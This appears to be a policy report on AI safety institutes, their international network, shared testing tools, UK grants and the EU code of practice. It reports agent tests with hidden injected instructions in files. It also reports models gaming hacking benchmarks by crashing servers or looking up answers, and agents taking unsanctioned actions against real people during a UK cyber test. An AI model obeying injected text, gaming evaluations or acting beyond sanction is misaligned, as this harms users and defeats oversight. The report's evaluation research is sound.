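Much of what foreigners know about AI safety in China also comes from Concordia AI. It counts the papers, writes the main English newsletter and tests the models, and it helped write both the Shanghai framework and the one with Z.ai. Its work is careful and unusually accessible, but it promotes cooperation on AI safety and so has an interest in showing that China takes the subject seriously. A second, independent count of the papers would make the growth figures much more reliable.

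China publishes many safety papers, and its standards committee writes about models that resist shutdown, so "follower" is a poor description of the country overall. The term is fairer for methods and access to models. Chinese researchers use a British testing tool, while there is little public evidence that leading Western developers rely on Chinese tools, and no Chinese institute is known to test American models before release. The most likely exception is open-weight models. Chinese companies have the most experience releasing them, so a sound Chinese method for deciding when to publish a model's weights would be useful to developers everywhere.

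## Institutes in other countries and their international network

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have set up safety institutes since the US and UK opened the first two in 2023. All of these countries except India belong to the international network. The network does not publish its members' staff numbers, so the table omits them. A dash marks a missing budget figure.

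| Country | Start | Announced budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | – | Guidance and evaluations, including a test of GLM-5.3 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$50 million for the host centre, from 2022 | Tests of agents and of models in several languages |
| South Korea | November 2024 | – | Tests of agents, international conferences |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Safety research, advice on reporting evaluations |
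| France | January 2025 | – | Coordinating the evaluation work of public laboratories |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | – | Research shared among universities |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | A$29.9 million | Evaluations, partnership with UK AISI |

The Canadian institute's budget is about US$7 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget, which the press has estimated. The Australian institute has about US$20 million in total, roughly a quarter of what the British institute receives in one year.

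The number of institutes also overstates how much new research capacity governments have created. Singapore made an existing university centre its institute, and South Korea put its institute inside ETRI, a state electronics laboratory. The French institute, INESIA, coordinates bodies that already tested software or worked on cybersecurity.

Britain helped build several of these institutes. UK AISI agreed in February 2024 to work with the French research institute Inria, and in May it announced a partnership with Canada's institute, six months before Canada launched it.

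### The network and its members

The network builds on a statement of intent from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The US Commerce and State departments hosted the members' first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and China is not a member.

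The network's members met in Vancouver in July 2025. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reports an account of the meeting by the head of South Korea's institute. The members agreed to continue their joint safety research although their governments' approaches were diverging. They also discussed a new name for the network, since the UK and the US had renamed their institutes, but some members opposed the change.

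Five months later the opposition had given way, and at a December meeting in San Diego the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The objectors were presumably among the other eight members, so they seem to have been able to delay, but not prevent, a change that the two founders of the institute model had already made at home.

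The US has stayed in the network. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute says that it founded the network and takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". China is unlikely to join a body that a leading member describes in these terms.

### The third joint test

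The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, then a larger one whose results it published in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this third test in full. Every member except the US is listed as a participant. The participants wanted to learn how to test AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, so they hid the models' names and treated the scores as secondary.

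Singapore designed and led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran it on its own software, Moonshot. Its staff took most of the tasks from public benchmarks and rewrote them so that the model had to act, turning questions about how to do something harmful into instructions to do it. This part had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

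In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only by refusing outright. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were vague or risky in a way the user had not noticed. An agent might have to email a person who shared a name with another contact, or post several tweets, one of which contained a password. It could pass by asking for clarification or by completing the task without causing harm.

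Two models acted as agents and two others judged their behaviour. People fluent in each language then judged it too.

| Model | Role | Average result | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Passed 46% of tasks | 33–57% |
| B (smaller, open-weight) | Agent | Passed 23% of tasks | 14–35% |
| C (large, closed) | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 23% | 15–36% |
| D (smaller, open-weight) | Judge | Disagreed with humans on 28% | 23–41% |

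The pass rates are much lower than those of the second joint test, in which models only had to hold a conversation and reached about 99% in some categories. They are low partly because some agents could not use the tools. Such an agent failed a vague task even if it did nothing harmful, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in this kind of failure. A more capable model might therefore score higher without being any more cautious.

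The test also gives little support to the common belief that models are safest in English. The pass rate was about 40% in English and roughly 35% overall. With two models and one run of each task, there were only 312 results in English, so the difference could be due to chance. Only Model A did better in English.

The judges' errors are more informative because they affect every institute's work. Testers increasingly use one model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. In one task, the user told the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were more lenient than human graders in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin.

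The institutes divided the work by language and interest. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. France changed the judges' instructions, which had asked them to work out whether a request was malicious even though the testers already knew. South Korea compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tasks.

Translation caused problems that a test in English would not have revealed. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the recipient, and the error looked like a failure of the model. The participants also had to decide which parts of a program a Korean or Kenyan developer would write in the local language.

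No Chinese institution took part, but 31 of the tasks, about a fifth, came from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark by researchers at Tsinghua University. Chinese safety work can evidently reach Western institutes through publication even when Western governments exclude Chinese institutions.

### The hacking tests

Britain led the second part, on hacking, and supplied the Inspect evaluation software and a statistical tool named HiBayES. The two benchmarks were Cybench, which has 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode, which has 79 easier tasks. The American institute did not take part, but the testers used its published version of Cybench.

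Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two open-weight models, E and F, with identical settings, allowing ten attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then changed one setting at a time, and HiBayES separated the effect of each setting from the difficulty of the tasks.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's instructions, removing one of its tools, or doubling the token limit had no significant effect. Model E used up its tokens on 81% of the Cybench attempts it failed, but it was making so little progress that more tokens did not help. Newer models can use far more tokens productively, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, so testers cannot reuse limits set for older models.

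Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. In the full report, Seah and colleagues say that Model E did worse at high temperatures, while UK AISI's summary of the same test, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes the decline to Model F. The full report is more credible on this point because it also explains why Model F was unaffected: its other settings already stopped it from choosing very unlikely words.

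Bugs in the test environment may have mattered as much as any setting. The models encountered bugs in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were.

### From key practices to the Seoul guide

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement about evaluations. Most are basic scientific practices, such as stating the purpose of a test in advance, reporting uncertainty and describing methods well enough for others to repeat them. One point, that evaluations should cover different languages and cultures, reflects what the Singapore-led joint tests had examined.

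The members left five questions open, which shows how early this science still is. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they had not settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm. Without one, a tester can measure an ability precisely and still not know whether it is dangerous.

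The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference. By then, smaller institutes had taken up three of the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. Canada argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help an attacker. France advised evaluators with little money to first ask which result would change a decision, then run light tests before expensive ones.

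The network released its first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), at the same time as the meeting. The guide is for independent testers who run existing benchmarks with automatic marking. It tells them to score every model by the same criteria but allows different prompts if they want to measure the most each model can do. It also tells them to check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgements. The disagreements in the joint test strongly support this advice.

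The guide builds openly on NIST AI 800-2, the American institute's draft on the same subject, and takes from it the three principles of comparability, realism and cost control in test design. It recommends both Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as software. Its method is clearly influenced by the American and British institutes, with a Singaporean contribution.

However, its scope is narrow. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Safety institutes need good methods most in these areas. The members plan to cover agents next.

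### The Singapore Consensus

The network's guidance covers how to test, while the Singapore Consensus covers what to study. Many Chinese researchers contributed to the Consensus. Singapore organised the first meeting in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and a second in May 2026, with 13 countries represented.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) groups the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. Preparing society became a separate area in 2026 because incidents of misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new priorities include safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models, tests that still work when a model recognises them, and ways to check the AI systems that developers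 now use to supervise other AI systems.

Of the 14 members of the steering committee, five work at Chinese organisations, four at American ones, three in Singapore and two in Canada, and none works in Britain. The lead writers come from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI in Beijing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority supplied four of the seven members of the secretariat, and Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute supplied the rest. The contributors' pages list no funder, but Singapore evidently did much of the organising.

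The British and American governments clearly did not run this process. One listed contributor is from UK AISI and none is from the American institute. Others work for Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda that drew heavily on British and American work. It lists 13 research frameworks used for the first edition, besides the International AI Safety Report, and five of them came from UK AISI, NIST, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese and Singaporean scientists then helped to revise and endorse the agenda. Their agreement still matters, because they could have rejected its emphasis on loss of control.

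Participants may also have found agreement easy because the document covers only technical research, not policy, and its list of priorities commits nobody to fund the work. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals lose little by sharing what they learn, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety.

Singapore has pursued some of these priorities with its neighbours. Singapore AISI's page on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes a challenge in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. The applications protected data inconsistently across languages. In a joint test with South Korea, agents sometimes completed realistic office and customer-service tasks correctly but mishandled private data. Neither project needed British or American leadership, and both concern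 risks that matter to any country buying AI products, even one without a frontier developer.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's role is much larger in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities, its risks and how to manage them. Thirty nations agreed to the project at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead it. The second edition appeared in February 2026.

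*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists nine people from UK AISI and five from the Canadian institute Mila in its secretariat. The British Crown owns its copyright. In January 2025 the British government said it would provide the secretariat until the participants agreed on a long-term international home, and a year later the work was still in London. Britain therefore presumably paid much of the cost.

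Of the 24 people in the main writing group, 19 worked at American or British organisations and one worked in China, at Concordia AI. The two lead writers were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria in France.

Two safeguards limited British control. The independent writers had full discretion over the content, and 29 countries, including China and India, each nominated an adviser to comment on drafts, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The US government backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Many American academics and companies still contributed, so the American influence came from them and from nonprofits rather than from the government.

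The choice of subject is better evidence that Britain and its partners have shaped the agenda. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio said the narrower scope followed wide consultation and would complement the work of a new UN scientific panel. The change also brings the report closer to what UK AISI studies.

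India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described a broader agenda in a foreword to the same report. He wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. A country that buys most of its AI from abroad may reasonably care more about a model that fails in Telugu than about one that hides its abilities from testers.

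Governments with other priorities can now pursue them in other forums. In mid-2026 the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on the first report from its scientific panel. China was also building up its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

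## How the UK and US institutes influence what the field studies

The UK and US institutes employ only a small part of the field, so they must influence its agenda mostly through other people's work. They can give researchers tools and money, tell them which risks matter most, and exchange staff with companies and independent groups. The British institute does all of this. The American institute has an annual budget less than half the total awarded by the British institute's largest grant fund, and it relies mainly on its guidance and its choice of risks.

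### Shared software

UK AISI made Inspect, its evaluation software, open source in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of questions and correct answers, one or more "solvers" that put each question to the model, and a scorer that marks the results. The AI Security Institute's documentation, *Inspect*, uses a version of the Sally-Anne test as an example, a psychological test of whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs.

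In one of the questions, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The evaluation runs as follows:

1. Inspect takes the story and the question from the dataset, along with the correct answer, "pantry". (If the question were about Noah, the answer would be "bucket", because Noah did not see the move.)
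2. A solver adds an instruction to reason step by step.
3. Another solver sends the text to the model and collects its answer.
4. A last solver has the model criticise its own answer and improve it.
5. The scorer gives the final answer and the correct one to a language model, which decides whether they agree. A simple text comparison could go wrong here, because the answer may be several sentences long.
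6. Inspect saves a log, so a person can check what the model did and whether the mark was right.

To test another company's model, a researcher only has to change the model's name in the command. The questions, instructions and marking stay the same, which makes the scores easier to compare.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work, as *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains. METR switched to Inspect in January 2026 from Vivaria, a tool it had built in 2023. Apollo and METR are two of the best-known independent evaluators, but no published figure shows what share of the field's evaluations run on Inspect.

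METR's switch also allowed a rare measurement of how much the software affects the results. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) compares five models on the same tasks with both tools. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks the model can complete half the time.

| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
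| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 completed significantly more tasks with Vivaria than with Inspect, perhaps because Vivaria's instructions suited them better. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, and they almost disappeared when METR ran three of the models on a larger set of tasks. METR could compare the results only because it had two tools. If every evaluator used Inspect, they could all underestimate a model in the same way without noticing.

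Shared methods also have a large advantage, because small differences in the rules can make scores meaningless. When CAISI searched its logs for cheating, it found that in at least 4.8% of runs on one of its hacking benchmarks, models had crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Other models had looked up solutions online. NIST therefore recommends standard rules for what an agent may do in each benchmark. If one laboratory allows internet searches and another forbids them, their scores aren't comparable, even if both use the same questions.

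Inspect has probably changed how researchers test models more than what they test them for. METR was measuring the length of tasks models could complete before it adopted Inspect, and Apollo was already studying scheming. The ready-made evaluations make some subjects easier to study, but a researcher can use Inspect to write a test for bias as easily as one for hacking.

Other evaluators can now copy the institute's set-up as well as its software, because the playbook published in June 2026 explains how it isolates untrusted code and manages its computing. Later that year, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. It described its security changes on 1 October. Evaluators who copied the earlier set-up would be wise to check whether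 those changes apply to them.

### Grants

The UK AI Security Institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute announced its first 60 grants. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

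The fund's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate the press used for the institute's budget, or roughly 30% of what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024. This makes the fund a major but not dominant source of money for alignment research. The comparison is inexact because the fund's grants can last more than a year, and because some of its money comes from philanthropists, so the two figures overlap.

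The successful projects are in eight countries, which the government did not list in its announcement. The institute's three examples are all in North America:

- LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is whether making a system forget certain things could improve its behaviour.
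- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

These projects bring in people from outside the usual AI safety groups, but the fund's scope is narrow. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A study of whether a hiring model discriminates against women would probably not qualify.

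The institute also does not set this agenda alone. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the other backers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* names seven advisers, most of whom work at American universities or organisations. One is Bengio, whose non-profit received a grant. Expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals, but neither announcement explains how the fund handles conflicts of interest like this one.

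The fund's future influence is uncertain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, but *The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and mentions other academic grants instead. Researchers who planned a career around the fund will have to look for other funding, at least for a while.

The institute's other schemes are smaller and cover more subjects. It awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems such as finance and healthcare (AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*). These grants total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's funding. The Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits worldwide £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse (AI Security Institute's *Grants*).

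### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name four months later. The UK institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle told Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

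Kyle gave two reasons for leaving out bias (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on, and that the department already dealt with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, as "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Birtwhistle accepted that national security was an essential duty but argued that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the AI Security Institute. Britain and the US had also just declined to sign a declaration at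 the Paris AI summit.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was instead concerned about the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which suggested that the government was turning to military uses of AI. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would investigate the dangers of those uses, but warned that superficial testing could give unsafe systems official approval. Khlaaf wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. This criticism would have applied under the UK institute's old name too, since it already depended on the companies' consent.

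The record partly supports both Kyle and Birtwhistle. Birtwhistle was right about the promise, because the institute's founding paper included effects on society among its four areas for early tests. But no title on the institute's list of posts from before the change mentions bias. Titles are an imperfect guide to what researchers did, but the government seems to have ended a commitment more than a large body of research. Kyle's point about other programmes is only a partial answer, because a grant competition cannot be used to test an unreleased model.

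The institute continued to study risks beyond weapons and hacking. The research agenda it published three months later covered six areas of risk, which Whittaker lists in *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published* as cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute has since published its large study of how AI persuades people, and research on whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter users, and how much AI raises productivity at work.

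The balance still favours security. The institute's list of posts to late October 2026 has five labelled as the work of its Human Influence team and 13 as the work of its Red Team, which tests safeguards and looks for misbehaviour. Many of the posts on hacking have no team label, so the real difference is larger. Birtwhistle feared the institute would neglect subjects including jobs, bias, inequality and the environment. It has clearly taken up jobs, but no post title mentions the other three.

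Government spending has moved in the same direction. In October 2026 Britain assigned £415 million of £621 million in listed AI funding to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, over seven times the value of the Alignment Project. If researchers choose topics that attract funding, this money will affect the field more than the institute's name.

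The American mandate prioritizes the same dangers. The two institutes' joint report on Kimi K3 is only weak evidence that they share priorities, because NIST says the way the model was hosted limited the selection of tests.

### The movement of people

UK AISI says its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its 2024 agreement with the US institute provided for exchanges of experts. People also move the other way. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed had come from UK AISI, and J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs.

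The careers of three former colleagues show how close these organisations are. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, wrote *AI safety via debate*, which proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. Irving became chief scientist at UK AISI, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute, and Amodei runs Anthropic, whose models both institutes test. People with the same background can cooperate easily, but they may also overlook the same problems.

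*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), a sociological study, suggests why this might matter. It examines how people who work on AI safety produce and spread their ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and concludes that these activities reinforce one another and sustain a single community. The community's central ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and the study of threats to human survival. Its members work across companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives it a lasting voice in debates about AI.

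Ahmed explained the reason for the study in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). In 2022 the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the community, and Ahmed wanted to know what effect the money would have. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from teaching, but did not look into the ideas behind the funding.

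The study describes a community in detail but does not measure how much of the field belongs to it. It examined places where this community gathers, so it was bound to find more agreement than it would have in, for example, a university department that works on robust image recognition. It also did not study the institutes themselves. Its findings make it plausible that recruits bring shared assumptions to the institutes, but nobody has published a count of moves between institutes, companies and non-profits, or compared what people studied before and after moving.

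### Has the field become narrower?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a different view of the field by reviewing mostly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two academic databases for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 papers. They read these and kept 383, leaving out, for example, those not motivated by a need for safe AI.

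Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some examples have the wrong labels. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including agents that rewrite their own code or cheat their reward system. Only some papers in this group directly discussed threats to human survival. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a broad extension of ordinary safety engineering and that people should not equate it with existential risk.

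Their result depends partly on how they searched. Their search terms included "robust", which brought in many papers on noisy data, but not "fair" or "bias". The review also leaves out most preprints, company reports and forum posts, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe publishes much of its work. The two studies cover different literatures, so they conflict less than they seem to.

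Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished the search for their review on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so their results describe the field's published research just before the institutes existed. Repeating the search for later years would show whether the field now studies different subjects.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) provide another baseline in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The connections between the two groups were concentrated in a few papers, with 5% of papers accounting for more than 85% of them. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within each group rose to almost 91%.

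The divide is less complete than it appears from those figures. Only 9.5% of the papers used terms from both safety and ethics, but 51% of the authors with at least two papers drew on both in their work. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years, so we cannot tell from their results whether the gap widened after the institutes opened or after Kyle removed bias from the UK institute's remit.

The conference counts by subject suggest that academics have not followed the institutes very closely. Only about 1% of the safety papers that Silva identified were mainly about dangerous capabilities or outside testing, where the institutes focus much of their effort. The institutes may have more influence on evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which publish many of their results as reports. The claim that the institutes have narrowed the whole field is therefore weak, although the UK institute's remit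 clearly narrowed in 2025.

### Cause or coincidence?

Even a clear change in what researchers study would not prove that the institutes caused it. Interest in hacking by AI models would have grown anyway once the models became good at it. AI companies also chose some of these subjects first. Anthropic, for example, published its first policy on dangerous capabilities two months before the first institutes were set up.

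It would be useful to compare British researchers with those in similar countries before and after February 2025. If research on bias fell from 10% to 7% of British AI papers, and from 9% to 7% of German and Canadian ones, at most the extra one-percentage-point fall in Britain could reasonably count as an effect of the British decision. This method could still miss some of the institute's influence, because German and Canadian researchers also read its work and apply for its grants.

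The Alignment Project offers a better test. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, leaving 41 without a grant. If most of those 41 teams did similar alignment research with other money, the fund mainly supported work that would have happened anyway. If they returned to their previous subjects while the funded teams stayed with alignment, the grants probably changed what people study. The comparison would be fairest among proposals that reviewers scored almost equally, since the strongest applicants might have found money elsewhere. The institute has the names and scores, so it could run this study itself or let an outside researcher do it.

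## The European Union's code of practice and the making of standards

The European Union has a much better claim to lead in standards than in research. Its AI Act is binding, and it also applies to American and Chinese developers who offer their models in Europe. But the EU does not lead in frontier models or institute research. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 includes only one from the EU, a French model. The EU's AI Office took part in the safety institutes' third joint test, but Singapore and Britain led it.

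### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through the market or society. The legal text in RGPD's *Article 55* requires them to test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

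The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) describes this as roughly the scale of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A fixed threshold soon covers many models that are no longer at the frontier. The experts who wrote the safety rules had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them, but in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

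### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The Act requires tests that reflect the state of the art but does not describe them. The European Commission described them in a code of practice published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for providers whose models pose systemic risk.

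The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the code to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Nine of the experts led the work on the safety chapter. The table uses the biographies that the European Commission (2024) published when it appointed them.

| Expert | Country | Post in 2024 | Related experience |
|---|---|---|---|
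| Matthias Samwald | Austria | Medical University of Vienna | Research on safe and reliable AI |
| Marta Ziosi | Italy | University of Oxford | Research on standards for frontier AI |
| Alexander Zacherl | Germany | Independent | Helped build UK AISI's technical team |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Université de Montréal, Mila | Research on AI since long before the institutes |
| Daniel Privitera | Italy and Germany | KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the first international safety report |
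| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Canada | University of Cambridge | Co-founded UK AISI |
| Marietje Schaake | Netherlands | Stanford University | Former member of the European Parliament |
| Markus Anderljung | Sweden | Center for a New American Security | Worked in the UK Cabinet Office |
| Anka Reuel | Germany | Stanford University | Research on technical AI governance |

Seven of the nine come from EU countries, but only Samwald and Privitera worked for an organisation in the EU. Two had helped set up UK AISI. The EU evidently had qualified citizens, many of whom had gained their experience in Britain or the US.

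Campos reports that the experts held more than ten workshops with model providers, and that METR and RAND, an American research organisation, contributed to the process. This gave the providers a chance to weaken rules they disliked, but also gave the experts access to people who had run such tests.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had reported 27 signatories in September 2025, and neither source explains the difference.

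Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer has signed. The code therefore covers the companies with the strongest closed models but not those with the best open-weight ones. The Act still applies to non-signatories if they offer their models in the EU. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

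### From company policies to European risk thresholds

The idea of a risk threshold came from the companies' own policies on dangerous capabilities, beginning with Anthropic's in 2023. Campos, who runs the risk-management organisation SaferAI and has rated these policies, thought companies chose whichever risks suited them and rarely described how the harm might happen.

The code's third draft, from March 2025, asked developers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, according to the legal information service Lexis+. The final version still lets them do so, but with conditions. The table compares the final version with the company policies as Campos described them in August 2025.

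| Question | Earlier company policies | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Each company chose | Four for everyone, plus others that the developer identifies |
| Where is the threshold? | Often no stated test score | Measurable levels, based on what the model can do |
| How likely is the harm? | No published estimates | An estimate of probability and severity |
| What if the risk is unacceptable? | Some allowed temporary safeguards | No further development, release or use until it is acceptable |

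The four risks that developers must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. UK AISI had been studying all four, although its work on manipulation has mostly concerned persuasion. Under the code, developers should also consider risks to privacy, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights, including subjects that the British government had removed from UK AISI's remit.

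The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to define levels of capability for each of the four risks, including at least one level that the model has not reached. If a developer had used UK AISI's simulated networks to define its levels for hacking, with The Last Ones as the first and Zero Energy as the second, it would now need a third level and a harder test to measure it, because GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time. The rule therefore depends on a continuing supply of new tests, and British and American organisations build most of them.

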